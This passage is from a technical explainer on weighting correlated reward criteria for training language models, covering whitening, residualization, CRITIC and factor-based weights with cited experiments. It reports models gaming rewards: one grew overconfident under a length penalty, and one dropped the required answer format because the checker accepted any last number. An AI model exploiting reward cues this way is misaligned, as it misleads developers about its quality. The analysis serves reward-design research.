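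This answers the objection better than subtraction does, because a useful extra check counts as content. But it depends on shortening a response without losing anything that matters. Kim, Oh and Lee check that the meaning is the same with an automatic classifier, which could miss the loss of a small but important qualification.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Hedges add length, so correcting for length can damage honesty. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a reward model's score minus a fixed penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). They ran the training four times at each penalty strength.

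| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The model became more confident while getting more answers wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues explain that after one cue is removed from a reward, the model can still exploit others that correlate with it, such as confident wording. They set the size of the penalty by hand, so it may have removed more than residualization would have.

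They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of existing responses can rule out this kind of side effect, even if the true quality of every response is known. To check for one, a developer has to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among new responses, and then measure other qualities such as confidence.

### Subtracting helpfulness from honesty

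Removing helpfulness from honesty is riskier, because the developer values both. In the running example, they correlate at 0.8, so the remainder of honesty has a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6. After standardizing it again, the developer has

honesty remainder = (honesty − 0.8 × helpfulness) / 0.6.

The remaining score measures how much more honest a response is than expected from its helpfulness. A response that is two standard deviations above the mean on both criteria gets (2 − 1.6)/0.6 = 0.67. A response that is two below the mean in helpfulness and one below it in honesty gets (−1 + 1.6)/0.6 = 1.00, so the much less honest response has the higher score.

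Adding the three scores with equal weights gives

helpfulness + honesty remainder + harmlessness = −0.33 × helpfulness + 1.67 × honesty + harmlessness.

If two responses are equally honest and equally harmless, the more helpful one now gets the lower total. You can't tell this from the effective weights, because each of the three terms on the left accounts for between 31% and 35% of the variance. Helpful responses still score above average because they are usually honest too, but a model that learns to be more helpful without becoming more honest loses reward.

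The coefficient on helpfulness is 1 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which is negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.71. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 is 0.94, which would give a coefficient of about −1.8. If the developer doesn't standardize the remainder again, the coefficient in the running example is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so helpfulness isn't penalized but counts for little.

The result also depends on which criterion the developer leaves whole. Two more invented responses, P and Q, both have average harmlessness, but P is more helpful and Q is more honest.

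| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Uncorrected sum | Total after subtracting helpfulness from honesty | Total after subtracting honesty from helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.53 | 0.33 |

The uncorrected sum ties them, but subtracting in either order produces a clear winner. Oddly, the criterion that the developer leaves whole ends up with the negative coefficient. The correlation of 0.8 is no reason to prefer one order over the other.

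The order matters only because the developer then gives the new scores equal weights. A weight of 1.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on the honesty remainder would restore the original sum. Residualization therefore adds no information about the responses and only changes the weights, so a developer who knows how much each criterion should count can set the weights directly.

Subtraction also increases the share of random error. Suppose a tenth of the variance of each score is error and the two errors are unrelated. The remainder contains all of the error variance in honesty and 0.64 times the error variance in helpfulness, so 0.1 + 0.064 = 0.164 of its 0.36 variance is error. That is 46%, compared with 10% for the original honesty score. Dividing the remainder by 0.6 then gives this noisier score the same influence as a full criterion.

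### Adding only what a rubric misses

The dependence on order can be useful when one score is meant to supplement others. Xia and colleagues found that the rubric for a single prompt covered only two to five of their dimensions. A general reward model trained on people's preferences may respond to qualities the rubric leaves out, but it also responds to those the rubric covers, so adding its score would count those qualities twice. Their method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), treats the preference score as one more dimension in FRDA but removes the overlap before averaging. It orders the standardized scores with the preference score last. It then keeps the first score and replaces each later one with its standardized remainder after a regression on all the earlier ones. This order-dependent procedure is called Cholesky whitening. Because the preference score comes last, it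 contributes only the part that the rubric scores can't predict, and it doesn't alter those scores.

Xia and colleagues compared five rewards on Arena-Hard v2.0, with the same model and the same averaging over late training steps as in their test of FRDA.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference score only | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.12 |
| Standardized dimensions plus preference score, no subtraction | 78.13 |
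| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the improvement over the rubric came from the preference score. Subtracting the overlap added 1.45 points, more than the rubric contributed when the researchers simply added it to the preference score. The evidence covers only one small model and one chat benchmark, because the researchers had no suitable preference models for science or medicine. Some of the gain may also come from changes to the rubric dimensions, since Cholesky whitening removes from each one whatever the earlier ones predict. The comparison doesn't include a run with the preference score first, which would have tested whether the order mattered.

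RSDC has a clearer justification than subtracting helpfulness from honesty, because the preference score is only meant to fill gaps. However, RSDC's equal weights can still produce negative coefficients. If the preference score correlated above 0.71 with a rubric dimension, a response that improved on that dimension alone could receive a lower reward.

### The dispute over overall ratings

In the early 1980s, personnel psychologists argued about subtracting halo from employee ratings. Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed in 1980 using partial correlation to subtract a supervisor's overall rating of an employee from the ratings of specific qualities. They took the overall rating to reflect the supervisor's general impression.

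Murphy, Hulin and Harvey each published a critique in 1982. Murphy (1982) argued in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* that the method assumes specific qualities should be unrelated to overall performance, and so treats any correlation as rater error. Good employees tend to be good at several things, so subtracting the overall rating removes some true performance along with the halo. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied in *Statistical control of halo*, suggesting more accurate ways to estimate how strongly ratings of different qualities should correlate.

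In the running example, suppose an LLM judge's overall score is the average of its helpfulness and honesty scores. Subtracting that average from each score leaves (helpfulness − honesty)/2 for helpfulness and the negative of that for honesty. F is one standard deviation above the mean on both criteria and G is average on both, but after the subtraction each gets 0 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty. The two remainders correlate at −1, whether the original correlation of 0.8 came from halo or from real differences in quality.

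Murphy's objection therefore applies to any developer who subtracts a judge's overall score from the scores on the separate criteria, because the overall score reflects capability as well as halo. Length is safer to subtract, because a program can count it without relying on the judge's impression and few developers value it for its own sake.

*Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) repeats the warning about true variance and proposes treating halo as a suppressor variable, which improves a regression's predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor. A developer could apply this by collecting trustworthy honesty labels for a sample of responses, for example by comparing each claim's accuracy with how confidently the response states it. The developer would then regress these labels on the judge's honesty score and overall score. If the overall score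 gets a negative coefficient, subtracting some of it makes the honesty score more accurate, and the regression estimates how much to subtract. If the coefficient is positive, the overall score contains information about honesty that the honesty score lacks, and subtracting it would make the honesty score less accurate.

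## Can correlations or factors set the weights?

Residualization requires a developer to choose one criterion to leave unadjusted, and that choice can determine which response ranks first. Other methods avoid the choice by calculating a weight for every criterion from the whole correlation matrix. They are easy to automate because they need only a set of scores, not labels or a statement of which criteria matter.

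### Four schemes for the running example

Whitening transforms all the scores together so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Many transformations do this. The symmetric one, also called ZCA whitening, gives the decorrelated components described earlier. It maximizes the sum of the correlations between each new score and its own original, and it multiplies the scores by Σ^(−1/2), the symmetric matrix that gives the inverse of Σ when multiplied by itself. In the running example, the new scores are

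whitened helpfulness = 1.49 × helpfulness − 0.74 × honesty − 0.03 × harmlessness

whitened honesty = −0.74 × helpfulness + 1.49 × honesty − 0.03 × harmlessness

whitened harmlessness = −0.03 × helpfulness − 0.03 × honesty + 1.00 × harmlessness.

Adding them gives an ordinary weighted sum of the original scores, with the multipliers listed earlier: 0.72 × helpfulness + 0.72 × honesty + 0.94 × harmlessness. Helpfulness and honesty have equal weight, and responses P and Q, which tied until one criterion was subtracted from the other, tie again.

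Inverse-correlation weights follow from the earlier reading of a weight as a criterion's covariance with the composite. If v is the list of coefficients, the covariances are Σv, so v = Σ^(−1)w. With equal nominal weights, helpfulness and honesty share one coefficient, a, and harmlessness has another, c:

1.8a + 0.1c = 1

0.2a + c = 1.

The solution is a = 0.51 and c = 0.90, as in the earlier table.

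The CRITIC method subtracts each of a criterion's correlations with the other criteria from one, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the criterion's spread. Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis proposed it in *Determining objective weights in multiple criteria problems* (1995) for decisions where asking people for their preferences is difficult or undesirable. Standardized scores all have the same spread, so only the correlations matter here. Helpfulness and honesty each get (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.1) = 1.1, and harmlessness gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

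Principal-component weights are the coefficients of the sum that gives the first eigenvalue, called the first principal component. They are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.17.

The table rescales each set of coefficients to add up to 100%, apart from rounding. It also gives the totals for F, the detailed but slightly reckless response, and G, the ordinary but careful one.

| Scheme | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Effective weight of harmlessness | F | G |
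|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Symmetric whitening | 30% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Inverse correlation | 26% | 26% | 47% | 47% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| CRITIC | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| First principal component | 45% | 45% | 11% | 3% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Whitening gives each criterion about a third of the variance. Inverse-correlation and CRITIC weights go further and come close to treating helpfulness and honesty as one criterion. Principal-component weights make the double counting worse.

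The methods differ more clearly when a developer enters criterion A twice alongside an unrelated criterion B. Equal weights give A 80% of the score's variance. Inverse-correlation weights give A 50%, the share it would have if entered once. (The correlation matrix has no inverse when two criteria are identical, so this is the limit as their correlation approaches 1.) Whitening gives A 67%, because each of the three entries gets an equal share even though two are the same. CRITIC also gives A 50%, but only by coincidence. If the developer adds another unrelated criterion, CRITIC gives A 47% when its fair share is a third. The first principal component gives B no weight.

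### Principal components and factor-based weights

The first principal component keeps as much of the variation among the responses as a single number can. It is a reasonable summary when all the scores measure one thing, as Ren and colleagues assumed for capability benchmarks. It is a poor way to combine separate concerns, because it gives a criterion more weight for rising and falling with others. The OECD handbook lists this as a weakness of the method, along with sensitivity to outliers, small samples and revised data.

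The handbook's own factor-based weighting keeps several factors, so a criterion that stands alone can have a factor to itself. It works in four steps:

1. Keep the factors that have eigenvalues above 1, explain more than 10% of the variance each, and explain more than 60% together.
2. Rotate the factors, which means redefining them so that each criterion loads mainly on one.
3. Group each criterion with the factor on which it loads most, and weight it within the group by its squared loading.
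4. Weight each group by its factor's share of the variance that the kept factors explain, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.

With two factors, the rotated loadings in the running example are 0.95 for both helpfulness and honesty on one factor and 1.00 for harmlessness on the other. The other loadings are about 0.05. The factors explain 64% and 36% of the variance they jointly cover, and the final weights are 32% each for helpfulness and honesty and 36% for harmlessness. With these weights, harmlessness accounts for 28% of the composite's variance, compared with 24% under equal weights.

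The correction is small because a group with more overlapping criteria explains more variance and so gets more weight. According to the handbook, weighting of this kind "intervenes only to correct for overlapping information", but it doesn't correct for an exact copy at all. If A appears twice and B once, each of the three entries gets a third of the weight, and A still accounts for 80% of the variance.

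The result also depends on technical choices. As with the Kaiser criterion, the factor for harmlessness falls just short of the eigenvalue cutoff. A developer who followed the rules strictly would keep only the first factor, which explains 61% of the variance, and give harmlessness a weight of 3% instead of 36%. The handbook applies the cutoff less strictly in its own example, a technology index for 23 countries, where it keeps a factor with an eigenvalue of 0.9. In the same example, the university indicator has a weight of 0.16 with one standard extraction method and 0.02 with another.

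### Whitening a judge's checklist

The choice between these schemes is less arbitrary when the composite has a single purpose, such as picking the better of two responses. For this task, Shen and colleagues choose the weights that minimize their error bound, described earlier. These weights are proportional to Σ^(−1)μ, where μ again lists how informative the criteria are and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise. But estimating μ requires labelled comparisons, which developers often lack.

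Shen and colleagues get around this by assuming that the criteria are equally informative after whitening. The best weights are then Σ^(−1/2) applied to a list of ones, called whitened uniform weights. If a developer instead assumes that the original criteria are equally informative, the best weights are the inverse-correlation weights. Both assumptions are guesses about μ. If the noise had the correlations in the running example, the whitening assumption would make helpfulness and honesty each about 28% more informative than harmlessness.

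The weights were tested as the last step of a longer method for writing checklists. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most responses meet does little to separate them. One filter then removes criteria that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. Another removes a new criterion if a language model judges that an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, usually with about 20 criteria.

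The table shows how often two judges picked the better response on JudgeBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of about 10,200 human preferences.

| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| New checklist, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| New checklist, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
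| New checklist, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, better criteria account for 14.4 of the 17.7 points gained, and whitening for the other 3.3. The test has only 350 pairs, so whitening's lead over the language model's weights is about three pairs. But whitening came first in all four columns, and with Llama as the judge it contributed half of the gain on JudgeBench and two thirds on PPE. Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on the checklist scores, and whitening beat equal weights by 1.5 to 2.5 points on two benchmarks.

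Whitening seems to help more when the checklist's criteria overlap more. When the process ran until 20 proposals had been rejected, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitening. The quality of the criteria still mattered more than the weights. When GPT-4o wrote the sample responses alone rather than together with Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy with whitening dropped to 62.3%.

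The redundancy filter misses some overlap. One prompt asks for the shortest possible sales email offering to speed up online shops' websites. Of the 30 criteria in the final checklist, two reward mentioning that a faster site ranks higher in search engines, and two reward tailoring the offer to the recipient's business. Whitening can reduce the weight of such pairs, but most of the 30 criteria reward adding something to an email that the user wanted short, and whitening can't fix that larger problem.

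### When whitening reverses a criterion

All the examples so far have equal nominal weights. With unequal weights, whitening can give the lighter of two overlapping criteria a negative coefficient. Olaleye and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. If two standardized rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b, and correlate at ρ, the coefficient on the lighter one is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

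The formula splits the two rewards into what they share and how they differ. When ρ is high, the difference has little variance, so whitening magnifies it. The difference enters the total as the heavier reward minus the lighter one, so magnifying it eventually turns the lighter coefficient negative. This happens when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

For a = 1 and b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the coefficients are 2.94 and −2.01.

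If a developer whitens only helpfulness and honesty, which correlate at 0.8, honesty gets a negative coefficient whenever its nominal weight is less than half that of helpfulness. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the coefficients are 1.27 and −0.30, so a developer who wanted honesty to count a little would penalize it among equally helpful responses. At the HelpSteer2 correlation of 0.94, the criterion with the lower weight gets a negative coefficient whenever its weight is less than 70% of the other's.

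Inverse-correlation weights turn negative even sooner, when ρ exceeds b/a. With three or more criteria, they can turn negative even if the nominal weights are equal. Suppose helpfulness correlates at 0.6 with both accuracy and clarity, which correlate with each other at only 0.1. The inverse-correlation coefficients are −0.26 for helpfulness and 1.05 for each of the others. Whitening gives 0.46, 0.90 and 0.90. CRITIC weights can't turn negative, because one minus a correlation is never below zero.

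Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. They gave the accuracy reward a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.3. The model earned the format reward only if it answered correctly in the required wording, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training. Under whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. The answer-checking program accepted the last number in a response, so the model could drop the required wording and still earn the accuracy reward. Accuracy rose to 0.81 under whitening, but a standard method that doesn't whiten raised it to 0.86 and increased the format reward too.

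By step 50 the model's behaviour had changed so much that the correlation between the rewards had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold. But the method estimated the correlation with a slow moving average that still reflected the early batches, so the coefficient stayed negative while the format reward collapsed.

In the tool-calling runs described earlier, whitening did no such damage, but it didn't clearly help either. The table compares it with the same standard method. The maximum possible training reward differs between rows, so results can only be compared within a row.

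| Number of rewards | Training reward, standard | Training reward, whitened | Accuracy on new tasks, standard | Accuracy on new tasks, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, the whitened runs had a higher training reward in all ten pairs of runs but were no more accurate on new tasks. The higher training reward may not come from whitening, because these runs also standardized rewards across the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and Olaleye and colleagues tested the two changes separately only with two rewards. Length had a negative whitened coefficient here too, averaging −0.15 with three rewards although its nominal weight was 0.3. This probably mattered less than in the mathematics runs because the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about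 0.76 once a response had earned any credit for accuracy.

Olaleye and colleagues suggest setting negative coefficients to zero, or turning whitening off when a reward with a negative coefficient keeps falling, though they haven't tested either. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless a constraint keeps its coefficient from becoming negative.

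### Combining correlations with stated importance

None of the four schemes accounts for what the developer thinks is important unless the developer supplies unequal nominal weights. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) blends CRITIC weights with importance ratings. For each prompt, a model writes three to five criteria and rates the importance of each from 1 to 3. The model in training writes eight responses, and a judge compares every pair on every criterion. A response's score on a criterion is the share of those comparisons it wins. CRITIC weights calculated from these scores are higher for criteria that separate the eight responses and don't repeat one another.

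In one example, the prompt asks for a love poem. The table shows the weights for its four criteria.

| Criterion | Stated importance | CRITIC | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an original poem | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| Expresses the requested contrast | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uses effective imagery or rhythm | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Keeps a sincere romantic tone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The blend hardly differs from the stated importance. The scores overlap heavily but about equally, with each criterion's average correlation with the others between 0.69 and 0.82. As Beauducel and Kock found, similar correlations don't move much weight from one criterion to another.

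The blending rule has an odd consequence. If a is the list of CRITIC weights and p the list of stated weights, the ratio of their shares in the blend is

(p·p)(a·a − a·p) / ((a·a)(p·p − a·p)),

where a·p means the sum of the products of matching weights. The rule favours whichever list is more uneven. When the stated weights are all equal, p·p equals a·p, the denominator is zero, and the blend consists entirely of CRITIC weights. A developer who declared helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness equally important would therefore get 27.5%, 27.5% and 45%, as if they had said nothing.

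After weighting the scores, the method measures how far each response is from the best and the worst result on every criterion, rather than adding the scores. The reward is the distance from the worst divided by the sum of both distances. Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the method and averaged the model's scores on four benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
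| Full method | 63.02 |
| Weights from principal components instead of CRITIC | 62.16 |
| Weights from spread alone, ignoring correlations | 61.46 |
| Distances adjusted for correlation (whitened) | 61.05 |
| Stated importance only | 60.24 |
| Full method's weights, but a plain weighted sum | 59.83 |

Weights that used the data scored 2.78 points higher than those based on stated importance alone, but correlation may explain little of this gain. The principal-component version keeps enough components to explain 85% of the variance and weights each criterion by how much of it those components capture. This gives more weight to criteria that vary together, whereas CRITIC gives them less, yet the two versions' scores differed by less than a point. Whitening the distances lowered the score by about two points, which conflicts with the gains from whitened checklists. The same model judged responses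 in training and in the benchmarks, so the scores may partly reflect how well each version suited that model.

### How many responses the weights need

Correlations estimated from a small sample are imprecise, and this affects some schemes more than others. If a developer measures a correlation of 0.1 on 100 independent responses, the true value could plausibly be from −0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the correlations of harmlessness with the other two criteria both vary over this range. With equal nominal weights, the coefficient of harmlessness stays within 39–41% under whitening, 46–48% under inverse-correlation weights, and 44–46% under CRITIC. Under principal-component weights it ranges from −14% to 23%, so a chance result could make the composite score fall as harmlessness rises.

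Unequal weights make whitening fragile too. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0.5, and they correlate at 0.8 in a sample of 100 responses. The true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.72 and 0.86. Over that range, the whitened coefficient on honesty falls from 0.10 to −0.12, so 100 responses aren't enough to tell whether the developer should reward honesty or penalize it.

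Near-duplicates need the most data. Olaleye and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error of whitened weights that is proportional to

K² / (λ³(N − 1)),

where K is the number of criteria, N the number of responses and λ a lower limit on the eigenvalues. In the running example the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2. If helpfulness and honesty correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would be 0.1, and the developer would need about eight times as many responses for the same guarantee. The limit is loose. In the runs with three rewards, it was 7.3 after 100 steps, while whitening changed the weights by a squared distance of only 0.25. It therefore couldn't rule out errors larger than the correction itself.

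Checklists written for a single prompt are even harder to weight, because each has its own correlation matrix. Eight responses scored on 20 criteria produce a matrix with at least 13 eigenvalues of zero, which has no inverse. A developer would need to collect more responses or adjust the matrix. With eight responses, even two unrelated criteria can easily show a correlation of 0.5 by chance. MatrixReward's weights describe the responses it is comparing, but they include this noise. They also change with every set of eight, so the same pair of responses could rank differently depending on the other six.

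### The same correlations from halo and from agreement

More data would fix imprecise estimates, but halo and real agreement could still produce identical correlations. Suppose a judge compares two responses on three criteria. Each score is a signal plus random noise. The signal is +μ if the first response is better and −μ if the second is, and the total variance of each score is 1. Both of the following cases give a correlation of 0.64 between the first two criteria and 0.16 between either of them and the third.

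In the agreement case, the first two criteria are accurate, with μ = 0.8, and the third is vague, with μ = 0.2. All the noise is independent, so the first two correlate only because they are usually both right. In the halo case, all three criteria have μ = 0.4, and the first two also share noise from the judge's general impression. The table assumes normally distributed noise and shows how often the composite picks the worse response.

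| Cause of the overlap | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 8.2% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Halo | 26.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |

Whitening gives weights of 31%, 31% and 38% in both cases, because it uses only the correlations. With halo, this slightly reduces errors. With agreement, it moves weight from the two accurate criteria to the vague one, and errors increase. The covariance matrix in the error bound describes only the noise, but a matrix estimated from unlabelled scores also contains the signal that the criteria share.

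If a judge scored harmlessness at random, the scores would be uncorrelated with the other two criteria. Their coefficient would be 40% under whitening, 47% under inverse-correlation weights and 45% under CRITIC, almost the same as for the real harmlessness scores. All three schemes give more weight to a criterion that differs from the others, whether it adds new information or only noise.

The developer could tell these cases apart by using a sample of trustworthy preference labels to estimate how informative each criterion is. They could then calculate Σ^(−1)μ without guessing μ from the correlations.
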